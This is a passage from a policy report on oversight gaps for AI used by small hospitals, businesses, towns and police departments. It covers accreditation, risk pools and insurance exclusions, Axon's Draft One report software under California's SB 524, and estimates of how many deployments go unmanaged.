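The gap in accuracy testing between independent and system hospitals grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in a year. Belonging to a system seems to matter more than size, since 65 percent of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds tested for accuracy, not far below the 74 percent of those with 400 or more.

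Even so, most of the hospitals that use predictive AI without having tested most of it belong to hospital systems. Out of 100 independent hospitals, 37 used predictive AI and about 15 had tested most of it, which leaves 22. Out of 100 system hospitals, 86 used it and about 65 had tested most of it, which leaves 21. These shares are almost equal because independent hospitals are much less likely to use predictive AI at all. System hospitals make up most of the total because about 70 percent of hospitals belong to systems.

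The survey probably overstates testing at small hospitals within systems. The question was whether someone had evaluated the models "using data from your hospital or health system", so a 20-bed hospital could answer yes if its parent had tested the model only on patients in a distant city. The answers were also self-reported, and about half of the hospitals replied.

In the 2025 round, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found generative AI in 77 percent of hospitals, more than double the 2024 rate, and predictive AI in 69 percent. The most common use was software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but showed no clear difference for generative AI. Richwine and colleagues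 did not report on local testing, so the most recent figures on it are from 2024, before most hospitals had any generative AI.

### Guidance for a hospital where one person has several jobs

The Joint Commission is a private body that inspects and accredits hospitals. Its accreditation is valuable because the federal government accepts it as evidence that a hospital meets Medicare's conditions. In September 2025 the Commission published *Guidance on The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health organisations and technology firms. The guidance has seven parts: policies and governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, ongoing quality checks, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training.

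Under the guidance, a hospital buying a sepsis model would first ask the vendor how it had tested the model and whether it would check the model on a sample of patients similar to the hospital's own. Someone with suitable technical knowledge would lead the work. Once the model was in use, staff would test it regularly, and more often than a scheduling tool, because a missed case could kill a patient. They would report failures to the vendor and, without naming the hospital, to an independent organisation that could warn others. The guidance encourages hospitals to use their existing committees and reporting systems, which should help the checks last.

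A very small hospital can follow all of this and still learn little about its model. Suppose it treats 20 sepsis cases a year and the model catches 16, or 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 percent, so the model could be missing anywhere from 6 to 44 percent of cases. For a large hospital with 500 cases and the same rate, the interval would be about 76 to 83 percent. Hiring a statistician would not help the small hospital much, because it has too few patients.

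The guidance is voluntary, even for accredited hospitals. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification in responsible AI use, which is also voluntary and assesses how an organisation manages AI, not the products themselves. A hospital can apply without Joint Commission accreditation, according to MedWrench. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large network in New Jersey, became the first health system to earn the certification.

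The Joint Commission took smaller hospitals into account. William Walders, its chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that an early draft was more specific about who should sit on a governance team. Staff left the roles open after realising that in some hospitals the chief operating officer is also the person "fixing the boiler". A small hospital can now qualify without creating a separate post for each role. But one person may end up choosing a tool, running it and judging whether it works, and patients can't tell from the certificate whether that is the case.

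### Where accreditation stops

Many small hospitals have no accreditor. The Joint Commission accredits about 30 percent of critical access hospitals, which is about 70 percent of those with any accreditation, according to its *Critical Access Hospital Accreditation Fact Sheet*. These figures imply that about 43 percent are accredited, and that around 740 of the 1,300 or so critical access hospitals are not. Those hospitals still have to meet Medicare's conditions, but government inspectors check them instead.

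Ordinary doctors' offices are even harder to reach. A memo from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists the kinds of facility with approved accreditation programmes. The list includes rural health clinics, outpatient surgery centres and dialysis facilities, but not family doctors' practices. The AI certification is for hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Walders said the designers had asked themselves whether the certification would work for a clinic in Oklahoma buying an ultrasound machine with AI. Such a clinic seems ineligible unless it belongs to a hospital or health system.

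A family doctor holds a personal licence, so a state medical board could spell out a duty to check AI-written notes, as bar associations have done for lawyers. The duty would be harder to enforce than it is in court, because the patient may never read the note and no one is paid to look for mistakes in it.

### Businesses with no professional body

The Census Bureau asks a national sample of employers about AI every two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that overall use was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. By June 14, 2026, 38.5 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 19.8 percent of firms with one to four, according to Princeton Info's *Census Bureau: AI takes a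 bigger role in business*.

Small firms are less likely than large ones to use AI, but far more of them do. If 19.8 percent of the country's 6.4 million small employers use AI, that is nearly 1.3 million businesses, compared with about 8,000 if 38.5 percent of the 21,041 large employers do. Large firms account for more of the total when firms are weighted by their number of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent with that weighting.

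Earlier Census figures are much lower, partly because the question changed. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and now it asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A plumber who used a chatbot to write invoices could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The survey still covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out most small ones.

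Other sources miss the informal use that matters most here. JPMorganChase tracks small businesses' payments for AI services, so its data leave out free chatbots and AI features inside other software. JBizNews reports that nearly 82 percent of firms with fewer than five employees called AI "not applicable" to their business. The figure is presumably a share of non-users, since about a fifth of such firms use AI. Some of these non-users are surely right, but others may not realise that they already use AI, for example in an accounting program that sorts expenses.

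Official statistics on written AI policies by firm size don't seem to exist. Private surveys of small businesses are a poor substitute because many come from software companies that ask their own audience. Capsule CRM, which itself sells software to small firms, notes that one well-known survey leans towards growing companies and another draws on the surveying firm's own contacts. Owners who answer such surveys are probably more likely than most to have a policy. Adding a question to the Census survey about whether the business has written rules for employees' use of AI would give a much better figure, and the question could be repeated every year.

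Few of the smallest firms are likely to have a written AI policy. Nobody asks them for one, and a business with two employees may settle the matter in conversation. A spoken rule can work well enough there if the owner knows which customer details must stay out of a chatbot, but no association has a duty to tell her.

### What a licence, an inspector and an opponent can each do

| | Lawyers | Hospitals and clinics | Ordinary small businesses |
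|---|---|---|---|
| What the professional body can take away | The licence to practise | Accreditation, where the hospital has it | Nothing |
| AI duty from that body | Binding, through existing rules of conduct | Voluntary guidance and certification | None |
| Who is likely to notice a mistake | Judges and opposing lawyers, in court filings | Staff, and sometimes patients | Customers, if they can tell |
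| Largest gap | Advice, contracts and wills | Doctors' offices and unaccredited hospitals | Nearly everything |

Individuals hold professional licences, so licensing rules cover offices of any size, including the solo practices that most other arrangements miss. Accreditation is for organisations and takes staff time to earn, so the smallest are the least likely to have it. But an accreditor sends inspectors on a schedule, whereas a bar usually waits for a complaint, as New York's regulator did with hiring software. If the Joint Commission made its AI guidance a condition of accreditation, its inspectors could ask to see a hospital's list of AI tools without waiting for someone to be harmed. This still wouldn't cover the roughly 740 critical access hospitals that have no accreditor.

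Lawyers need a licence to practise and face opponents who can check their filings, yet invented citations have kept appearing. That should lower expectations for fields with neither safeguard. A small law office most likely lacks a second person to read the work, and neither a licence nor the threat of a fine provides one.

State bars could still make better use of their contact with every lawyer. Pfefferkorn suggests that every state require training on AI research tools, and that every court require lawyers to sign a declaration that they understand the tools' limits and have taught their staff about them. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to file fake citations even after signing. To find them sooner, a bar could pick a few hundred filings at random each year and check whether the cited cases exist. At 20 minutes each, 300 filings would take one person two and a half weeks. The bar could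 also use the results to estimate how often filings contain fake citations, which it can't do by counting only those that judges notice.

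## Can insurers, joint buyers and vendors supply the missing capacity?

A small town deals every year with an insurer, software vendors, and often a cooperative that negotiates its purchases. All of them employ people with skills the town lacks, and they can reach its clerk-treasurer without waiting for her to join a network or find a template.

### An insurer that towns own

In a risk pool, each town pays a yearly contribution into a shared fund, and the fund pays when a resident sues the town or a storm wrecks its trucks. The pool buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover losses too large for the fund. Colorado's main municipal pool, CIRSA, dates from 1982 and covers property, liability and workers' compensation. It insures 90 percent of the state's municipalities. It makes no profit, and only municipal officials sit on its board.

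A pool saves money whenever it prevents a loss. For example, CIRSA uses hail alerts to help towns protect their vehicles, its claims manager explained in InsuranceNewsNet's *Q&A*. According to CIRSA (2024), members also get free training videos and a personal team of representatives to advise them.

Pools can also offer discounts. Suppose a town pays $30,000 a year for liability cover, and its pool takes 2 percent off for towns that list their AI tools and check their vendors. The $600 discount would pay for 20 hours of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. By the rough estimates used earlier, that is about enough for the list and one vendor check, but not for monitoring. If 245 such towns took the discount, the pool would give up $147,000 a year, so it would need to prevent roughly one claim of that size every year to break even. The pool has no record of AI losses from which to judge whether the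 discount would prevent that much.

A pool's strongest sanction is to withdraw cover. Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) describes insurers and pools that inspect police departments, supply model policies and threaten to drop departments that don't improve. Maywood, a small city in California, disbanded its police department in 2010 after losing its insurance. Such a threat works on small places because they can't afford to pay large claims themselves, but it is far too drastic for a missing chatbot policy. It would also fit poorly with how CIRSA (2024) describes itself, as accountable to its members and looking for ways to cover them.

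### Thirty-seven items

CIRSA has so far relied on advice. *Embracing the Future* (Cotton-Baez, 2024), written by one of the pool's lawyers, introduced members to generative AI. The advice became much more specific in July 2026 with the *Municipal SB 26-189 Readiness Checklist* (CIRSA, 2026), which helps towns prepare for Colorado's rules on automated decisions.

The checklist has 37 items. A town first lists its AI tools, including those that employees use without approval, and asks its vendors whether recent updates added scoring, ranking or prediction. It then answers nine questions about each tool, such as what personal data the tool processes and which decisions its output affects. The remaining items cover human review, contracts, notices to residents, policies and training.

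The question about updates is probably the most useful one for a small town. CIRSA warns in the article accompanying the checklist that the most significant risk may come from a feature inside familiar software. The Indiana town's meter-reading flags arrived this way, and a clerk could ask her billing company about updates in a two-line email.

The pool's lawyers have also done work that small towns would struggle to do for themselves. CIRSA points out that Colorado's law exempts certain chatbots only if the town has an acceptable use policy that forbids using them for important decisions about people. This gives councils a practical reason to adopt a short written policy, since it can exempt ordinary office use of these chatbots.

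The checklist still leaves a town with a lot of work. At ten minutes a question, answering its nine questions for ten tools would take 15 hours, and some of them are hard. One is whether a tool's output is a "non-de minimis factor" in a decision, and CIRSA tells members to take specific legal questions to their own lawyers. The town also has to find the trained reviewer the checklist calls for, who must be able to overrule the software. CIRSA's separate advice on software contracts recommends consulting the IT department "if your organization has one", so some members may have no IT staff to help.

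No item on the checklist affects what a town pays or whether the pool will cover it. The state isn't paying for the work either. The Colorado Municipal League's *2026 Colorado Laws Enacted Affecting Municipal Governments* (2026) lists the law as a new unfunded mandate.

Other organisations that insure local governments are at a similar stage. *Creating an AI Policy for Municipalities*, a bulletin from Rural Municipalities of Alberta for its Canadian members, covers what a policy should consider. Risk pools in the United States use AI too, and according to AGRiP's *Intelligence* (2025), their national association has given them a checklist for questioning their own brokers, claims administrators and software suppliers.

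A pool's interests only partly overlap with those of residents. It wants fewer claims, but many AI mistakes never become claims. A household that wrongly loses a discount on its water bill may never learn that software was involved. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law, so a breach may cost the pool nothing unless the resident can also sue under another law, such as one against discrimination. A pool that has to defend a town in court might even prefer that the town keep fewer records.

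### What cyber insurance changed

Insurers have been trying to improve their customers' computer security for more than 20 years. In theory, they charge careless customers more until those customers improve. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) found the effect weak. Insurers rarely wrote basic security measures into their contracts, and their discounts gave customers only a small reason to spend more on security. They did pay for experts to help after an attack, which is valuable to a small office with nobody to call. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a British study, reached similarly disappointing conclusions.

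Ransomware then made claims much more expensive, and insurers became stricter. Many began to refuse customers that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 76 percent of insured organisations said investing in their defences had helped them qualify for cover. But Sophos sells such defences and surveyed only organisations with at least 100 employees. The evidence suggests that strict conditions can change behaviour, but it doesn't cover very small organisations, such as a five-person office.

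Customers also describe their own security on the application form, and insurers may not check the answers until there is a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication widely, but Travelers found that only the firewall had it. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. A town could lose its insurance in the same way if a clerk ticks "yes" beside "staff review all AI output" when they don't.

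Insurers can compare what customers did with what went wrong, which almost nobody else can do. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, matched customers' answers to cyber risk questionnaires with their claims and found that some security measures were much more closely associated with fewer incidents than others. Multi-factor authentication helped only when a customer used it everywhere. A similar comparison for AI would show which oversight practices are worth a clerk's time. CIRSA alone has too few members to produce enough claims, but the country's pools could combine their records.

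### When insurers exclude AI

Some commercial insurers have instead begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made new exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. One removes general liability cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability that applies to almost any use of AI. These clauses are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many small customers have one in their policies.

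Suppose a family letting agency uses a chatbot to summarise references, and the chatbot invents a criminal record for an applicant. The agency passes the summary to a landlord, and the applicant sues for defamation. Under either Verisk exclusion, the agency would probably have to pay any damages itself, and if it couldn't, the applicant would get nothing.

For small deployers, AI exclusions seem more likely to leave harm uninsured than to prevent it, though they are too recent for the claims record to settle the question. An exclusion might improve practice if owners noticed it and could get the cover back by adopting certain checks. But a small business can easily miss one new page in a renewal packet, and a plain exclusion doesn't tell the owner what to do differently. An insurer that no longer pays for AI mistakes also loses its own reason to give advice.

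Conditional cover would give small customers a clearer incentive. An insurer could, for example, cover AI claims in full for offices that have a written rule and a named reviewer, but only up to $50,000 for offices without them. Risk pools are well placed to try this because they write their own coverage documents and don't have to use Verisk's wording. Their reinsurers could still insist on an exclusion, and a small pool would find it hard to refuse.

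### One review for many towns

Towns can sometimes buy software through a cooperative purchase, in which a lead agency asks vendors for competing bids and signs a contract that other governments can also use. A town of 1,200 can then get terms that a large city's lawyers negotiated.

The GovAI Coalition has applied this approach to AI. Its online contract hub had more than 50 contracts in August 2025, and its registry held more than 50 completed vendor fact sheets. A clerk whose vendor would ignore her questions may find that the vendor has already answered them for San José. But these collections are small, given that every accounting, billing and records program may contain AI. Somebody also still has to judge the vendors' answers.

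A town that buys through a shared contract still has to find out whether the product suits its own equipment, such as old water meters. Many purchasing cooperatives are funded by a fee that vendors pay as a percentage of sales. They earn more when members buy more, which can bias their choice of products. A reviewer on a salary paid by the towns would not have this incentive to recommend a purchase.

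Here is a rough calculation of what that reviewer might cost. Assume that 60 towns share one person, who works 1,600 hours a year and costs $140,000, including benefits, travel and some legal help. Each town uses eight AI tools, but many use the same ones, so there are only 40 products to review. Reviewing a product takes 20 hours, and each town gets another 10 hours a year for its own questions.

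(40 × 20) + (60 × 10) = 1,400 hours

One person could do this and have 200 hours left for incidents and software updates. Each town would pay $2,333 a year, or just under $2 per resident in a town of 1,200. The cost depends heavily on how many products the towns have in common and how many towns take part:

| Arrangement | Hours of review | Cost per town |
|---|---|---|
| 60 towns, 40 different products | 1,400 | $2,333 |
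| 60 towns, 80 different products | 2,200 | $3,208 |
| 30 towns, 40 different products | 1,100 | $4,667 |
| 60 towns, each reviewing its own tools at the same hourly cost | 10,200 | $14,875 |

Serving all 14,624 cities and towns with under 5,000 residents would take 244 reviewers, at one for every 60 towns, and would cost about $34 million a year. The cost could be lower, because the reviewers shouldn't all have to examine the same billing program.

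Since 1980, rural water associations have sent "circuit riders", travelling specialists who help small water systems with problems their own staff can't solve. A risk pool, a county or a state municipal league could employ an AI reviewer to help small towns in much the same way. The reviewer could judge a vendor's accuracy figures and help a clerk write her questions. But 10 hours a year per town is less than an hour a month, so the clerk would still have to read her own letters.

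### When the federal money stopped

Local governments already have a shared service for computer security, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it and provides threat warnings, monitoring and help after attacks. When the federal government paid for these services, membership was free and more than 18,000 public bodies belonged, about 20 times as many as belong to the GovAI Coalition. That suggests small governments will sign up in large numbers for free, practical help.

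In March 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency cut about $10 million a year from the center's funding. The agency's remaining agreement with the center ended that September, and the MS-ISAC began charging for membership. Even a modest fee means a town clerk must ask the council for money and explain what the service does. The towns most likely to leave have the least money, and many also have no technical staff.

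A shared AI reviewer would face the same choice between grants and fees. A grant would let the poorest towns take part, but a new administration could end it. Fees would be steadier but would exclude some of the towns that most need help. If half of the 60 towns left, the cost to each of the others would double to $4,667, and more towns might then leave. Adding the service to a risk pool's ordinary contributions would avoid some of these problems, because towns need insurance anyway and wouldn't have to vote on a separate fee.

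### Settings that reach every customer

Software vendors can act on a much larger scale than any reviewer. If a vendor changes a default setting, the change can reach all its customers overnight, including towns that have never discussed AI. Most customers will probably keep the new setting because of the same inertia that makes new tasks lapse in city departments.

A vendor can set its product by default to keep a log, save the original output, label AI-written text and restrict who may use a feature. It has much less control over whether the tool was a sensible purchase or whether anybody reads the output carefully.

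Draft One, a program that drafts police reports, illustrates both sides. Axon, which makes Tasers and many of the body cameras American police wear, sells it as an add-on. When an officer stops recording, Axon's software transcribes the audio, and about five minutes later Draft One can turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer states the type of incident, adds any missing details, edits the draft and signs a statement that the report is accurate. The program works from the transcript and does not analyse the video.

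The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 using public records from police departments and found that the program did not save its original drafts. Once an officer copied the text into a report and closed the window, no record remained of which sentences the software had written. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices.

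The logs were also hard to use. EFF found no way for a department to export a list of the officers who had used Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not list which reports it had helped write. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 of its own, because it required a disclosure line in each one and could search for that text. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request, Axon exported the data from its own internal records, which gave a fuller account of the department's AI use than the department could easily produce itself.

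Axon responded in *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, an article from the technology site Ars Technica, that officers remain responsible for every report, that police have never had to keep interim drafts, and that an unalterable log has recorded each use of Draft One from the beginning. The comparison with ordinary drafts is only partly convincing, because an officer who rewrites her own sentences wrote both versions. With Draft One, a court may need to know whether the officer or the software first wrote that a suspect "made a threatening gesture", and the officer may not remember months later.

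### What California changed

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Police1. AGORA's *California SB 524* shows that the law requires a police report written even partly with AI to name the program and say that AI was used. The officer must sign to confirm the facts are correct. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on. Vendors may use the data to improve the system, but they may not sell it or use it for most other purposes of their own.

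The law applies to any local body that employs peace officers, so a department of four has the same duties as the Los Angeles police. It sets no specific penalty and does not assign anyone to inspect departments. But the California Public Defenders Association sponsored it, according to the California State Assembly, and public defenders have a good reason to ask for the drafts. They could catch violations, much as opposing lawyers catch invented citations in court filings.

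Axon then added a feature that lets departments keep the drafts. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the feature, planned for December 2025, as support for new legislation and lists it as available to local police throughout the United States. One state's law thus gave departments in the other 49 a new option. But Axon left the feature off by default, so each department has to turn it on.

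| Safeguard in Draft One | Setting in the May 2026 guide |
|---|---|
| Signed statement before the officer submits or copies the full report | Required |
| Log entry whenever an officer requests a draft | Automatic |
| Block on felonies and incidents with an arrest | On, but a department can turn it off |
| Original AI draft kept | Off |
| Obvious errors planted to test whether officers read the draft | Optional |
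| Minimum share of words the officer must change | Optional, from 10 to 40 percent |

Axon leaves draft storage off because it wants departments to update their own policies and record schedules first. That is reasonable for a department with a records manager. In a four-person department, the chief may never open the settings page, and a Californian chief who left storage off could break the law even though the software could have stored the drafts.

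A second setting is easy to get wrong. For reports drafted in Axon's evidence system, a department can have each draft deleted along with the recording it was based on. If the department keeps reports longer than recordings, it will delete drafts sooner than California's rule allows. The guide warns departments about this, but a cautious vendor could prevent the problem by giving Californian customers a single setting, on by default, that keeps each draft as long as its report.

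Axon has fixed some of what EFF criticised. Departments can now run a report on all their officers' use of Draft One. The log also records when an officer enters a blocked incident type and then changes the answer to get a draft. In a four-officer department, though, the officer who changed the answer may also be the one who reads the log.

Another new feature lets departments allow officers to generate a report without any recording, by speaking or typing an account of what happened. Draft One logs that the officer did so but does not store the account. The department can keep the AI draft, but nobody can check it against the officer's original account.

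### What the software cannot check

Draft One's optional tests of human review are clever but easy to pass. The program can insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and block the report's release until the officer deletes them. An officer can find these sentences by skimming and still miss a wrong street name or a misheard "yeah" that reads like a confession.

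The minimum-change rule has a similar weakness. In a 400-word draft, a 10 percent threshold requires changing 40 words, and moved words count as changes. An officer could meet it by swapping two sentences without checking any facts. The rule could also annoy an officer whose draft was already accurate.

Some mistakes are easy to spot. One of the articles on Axon by Cushing, Masnick and Maass for the technology site Techdirt is about an AI-generated police report in Heber City, Utah, that described an officer turning into a frog. An error that obvious is unlikely to end up in testimony. Plausible errors are more dangerous, and finding them takes an officer who remembers the incident and has time to read the report.

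A default setting also can't determine whether a department should have bought the tool. Axon's chief executive has said it could free up a quarter of an officer's time, but Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that the police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped it after a three-month trial because it didn't save time. Anchorage's department was large enough to organise a trial. A small one probably couldn't, but it could ask Anchorage about its results before signing a contract.

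Prosecutors can also reach small departments, because they decide which police reports to accept. According to EFF, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives written with the help of AI. That one memo applied to every department that sends the office cases, whatever its size, and did not require any of them to assess the software.

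Axon sells Draft One to police departments, not to the people described in the reports, and this explains some of its choices. A department may well prefer software that leaves fewer records for defence lawyers, so a vendor that insisted on keeping them could lose sales to a competitor. A law such as California's removes that disadvantage by requiring every department in the state to keep the same records.

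A joint buyer could do something similar by requiring in its contract that Draft One arrive with draft storage already on. A risk pool could then ask each police chief for a copy of the settings page at renewal. This would take the chief a few minutes and give the pool better evidence than a ticked box.

Somerville, Massachusetts, is considering a simpler rule that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions by the city. Councillors introduced the draft ordinance in November 2026 (Cortez, 2026, *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*). A ban gives up whatever time the software might save, but it leaves no drafts to store or settings to maintain, which would suit a very small department. The city can enforce the ban against Draft One by not buying it, but would find it much harder to detect an officer pasting interview notes into a free chatbot.

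## Where will unmanaged deployments be found?

Vendors can turn on a log for every customer at once, but they can't supply a town's own rule for using AI or an employee who follows it. Many places will keep using AI without such a rule or employee. Nobody has counted these places, but official population figures and a few stated assumptions give a rough idea of where they are.

### Counting places, then people

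For each size of town, the calculation is

places × share using AI × share of those users without a working practice

A working practice here means a written rule that somebody follows. Counting residents instead of places in the formula gives the number of people those towns serve.

The counts come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Reported Across Cities and Towns in All U.S. Regions* (2025), which covers July 2024. Newer counts exist, but this release also gives the number of residents in each size class.

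The shares are assumptions. In surveys by the Hoover Institution and the MissionSquare Research Institute, 25 and 46 percent of public employees, respectively, used AI, though only 17 percent of MissionSquare's respondents used it daily. A town counts as a user if at least one employee uses AI. If employees took up AI independently of each other, an office of three would include a user 58 percent of the time at the lower rate (1 − 0.75³) and 84 percent of the time at the higher one (1 − 0.54³). For an office of one, the chance would be 25 or 46 percent. Tiny offices are common, since about 47 percent of incorporated places have fewer than 1,000 residents, according to ProximityOne. Sixty percent seems a fair guess for places with fewer than 5,000 residents, but it could easily be wrong by 20 points.

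The first version also assumes that 10 percent of the smallest AI users have a written rule, which is close to ICMA's 2024 figure for governments of all sizes. It further assumes that every town with a rule follows it.

| Residents | Places | Total residents | Use AI (assumed) | Users with a rule (assumed) | Places using AI without a rule | Their residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 14,603 | 16.2 million | 60% | 10% | 7,886 | 8.8 million |
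| 5,000–9,999 | 1,670 | 11.9 million | 75% | 30% | 877 | 6.3 million |
| 10,000–49,999 | 2,389 | 52.8 million | 90% | 50% | 1,075 | 23.8 million |
| 50,000 or more | 817 | 133.4 million | 100% | 80% | 163 | 26.7 million |
| All | 19,479 | 214.4 million | – | – | 10,001 | 65.5 million |

On these assumptions, the smallest towns make up 79 percent of the places using AI without a rule but have only 13 percent of the residents. The 163 large cities have 41 percent of the residents.

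The next table changes only the share of the smallest AI users that have adopted a rule:

| Smallest users with a rule | Places without one, all sizes | Of these, under 5,000 | Residents, all sizes | Of these, in places under 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,001 | 79% | 65.5 million | 13% |
| 30% | 8,248 | 74% | 63.5 million | 11% |
| 60% | 5,620 | 62% | 60.6 million | 6% |

Raising the share of small towns with a rule from 10 to 60 percent would bring a rule to about 4,400 more towns. It would cut the number of places without a rule by 44 percent and the number of people living in such places by 7 percent. Persuading 33 more large cities, of average size for that group, to adopt a rule would reach slightly more people than the 4,400 towns would.

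The number of small towns that use AI without a rule depends just as heavily on how many use AI at all. If 30 percent use it and 60 percent of those have a rule, about 1,750 towns use AI without one. If 90 percent use it and 10 percent of those have a rule, the figure is about 11,800.

Both totals assume that every town and city with a rule follows it. If half of them ignore it, the number of places without a working practice rises by only 15 percent in the first version, from 10,001 to 11,491. The number of residents in such places doubles to about 133 million, because most of the rules are in populous places. A campaign to protect the most people might therefore do better to check whether big cities follow their policies than to seek new policies from villages.

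The calculation leaves out counties, townships and special districts. If one in five of the 40,199 special districts used AI and 90 percent of those had no rule, they would add about 7,200 unmanaged deployments, nearly as many as the small towns. This guess is based on even less evidence than the others, because the surveys of AI in local government hardly cover these districts.

### Five warning signs

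Even a good national estimate wouldn't show a state official which towns to call first, but five features should help: the organisation has no professional manager, it belongs to no association, nobody decided to buy the AI tool, no mandate applies, and no insurer asks about AI.

The lack of a manager is probably the most useful sign of an unmanaged deployment, because it usually means nobody has the job of writing a policy. Money seems to matter less than staff expertise. Half of the Pennsylvania officials surveyed by Silva and colleagues named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, compared with 38 percent who named the budget.

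It matters which associations a town belongs to. Henley noted in Route Fifty that a state municipal league is often the only professional organisation a small town deals with. A town may still get a model policy from its league if it doesn't belong to the national associations, but a town outside the league may hear only from vendors.

The absence of a purchase is better evidence about the tool than about the organisation. Large organisations have pockets of unmanaged use too, because an employee with a private chatbot account can get around the rules of a well-run city as easily as those of a village. The insurance question doesn't yet distinguish well between places, since even the most active risk pool has only offered advice. It would be more informative if some pools asked about AI at renewal.

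These features overlap. A town without a manager is also less likely to join an association, so a town with all five isn't five times as likely to have an unmanaged deployment as a town with one. No one has tested the list against a count of unmanaged deployments.

| Deployer | Warning signs usually present | Use most likely to go unmanaged | Who could still reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town under 1,000 people | All five, unless the state has a mandate | Letters, minutes, new features in billing software | State league, risk pool |
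| Water board or other special district | Most, though it normally has to buy metering software | Meter readings, leak alerts, board papers | Rural water association, risk pool |
| Police agency with fewer than ten officers | No policy staff, often no AI mandate | Report drafting, plate and face searches | Prosecutors, state law, risk pool |
| Unaccredited clinic or small hospital | No accreditor, few AI-specific duties | Appointment notes, risk predictions | Medical boards, Medicare inspectors |
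| Small business | Usually all five | Customer messages, bookkeeping, hiring | Software vendors, commercial insurers |

Water boards deserve more attention than they get. A small one may consist of a part-time operator and a few board members, yet water and wastewater was the most common AI use listed in ICMA's 2024 survey of local governments. Nineteen percent of respondents reported it, including for smart meters and leak detection. Most respondents were cities and counties, so the share among separate water districts could differ considerably. Silva and Wintemute attribute the recent growth in special districts to Colorado, Florida, Nebraska and Texas. The Texas training mandate should reach new districts there if they employ anyone who regularly works at a computer.

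The councils that fund small police agencies may not know which tools the agencies use, and they can't ask for use policies for tools they don't know about. In its 2024 survey of Michigan, CLOSUP found that 26 percent of police chiefs and sheriffs used licence plate readers, 10 percent used facial recognition and 3 percent used predictive tools. When CLOSUP asked officials of the local governments that fund the police about use and future plans, 36 percent were unsure about plate readers, 44 percent about facial recognition and 51 percent about predictive policing.

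Among Michigan jurisdictions with fewer than 1,500 residents that fund police in some way, 63 percent reported body cameras and 15 percent reported drones, up from 25 percent and 1 percent in 2015. A department that already has body cameras needs only one add-on to draft its reports with AI.

National figures suggest that police policies lag well behind police use of AI. *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*, a press release in the Elizabethton Star, describes a survey in which 23 percent of public safety professionals used AI in their daily work. Half of agencies had no AI policy, and 66 percent had given employees no formal training. The smallest agencies probably do worse than these averages because they have no one to run a course.

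The earlier figures allow a rough count of hospitals with unmanaged deployments. About 740 critical access hospitals have no accreditation. If they resemble critical access hospitals in general, half used predictive AI in 2024, and 41 percent of those hadn't tested most of their models for accuracy, which comes to about 150 hospitals. There is no way to make the same estimate for family doctors' offices, because the hospital survey doesn't include them.

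Small businesses outnumber all the other deployers. By the Census figures, nearly 1.3 million small employers use AI. If 80 percent of them have no written rule, about a million deployments are unmanaged, a hundred times the number estimated for cities and towns. Many of these firms do little with AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a census paper, found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. But AI can do serious harm even in a single function, such as when a small landlord uses it to screen tenants.

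### When software acts instead of drafting

An AI agent carries out a task by using accounts and programs itself. When a chatbot drafts a letter about an overdue bill, the clerk-treasurer has to copy it into an email and press send, which gives her at least one chance to catch a mistake. An agent connected to her email and billing accounts could write the letter, send it and change the customer's balance before she looked at any of it.

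Agents are riskier for small offices partly because one employee may have access to most of the records. In a city, different employees control payroll, billing and backups, so an agent working under one person's login can damage only part of the city's records. The Indiana clerk-treasurer does nearly all of those jobs. An agent with her passwords could reach everything she can, and the town's records might show its actions under her name.

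Few small governments seem to use agents so far. In MissionSquare Research Institute's *State and Local Government Workforce Survey 2026* (2026), which 606 human resource managers answered in February and March, only 4 percent of governments with fewer than 250 employees reported agents or chatbots that helped applicants or staff, compared with 19 percent of those with 2,500 or more. The question covered only human resources and did not separate agents from simpler chatbots.

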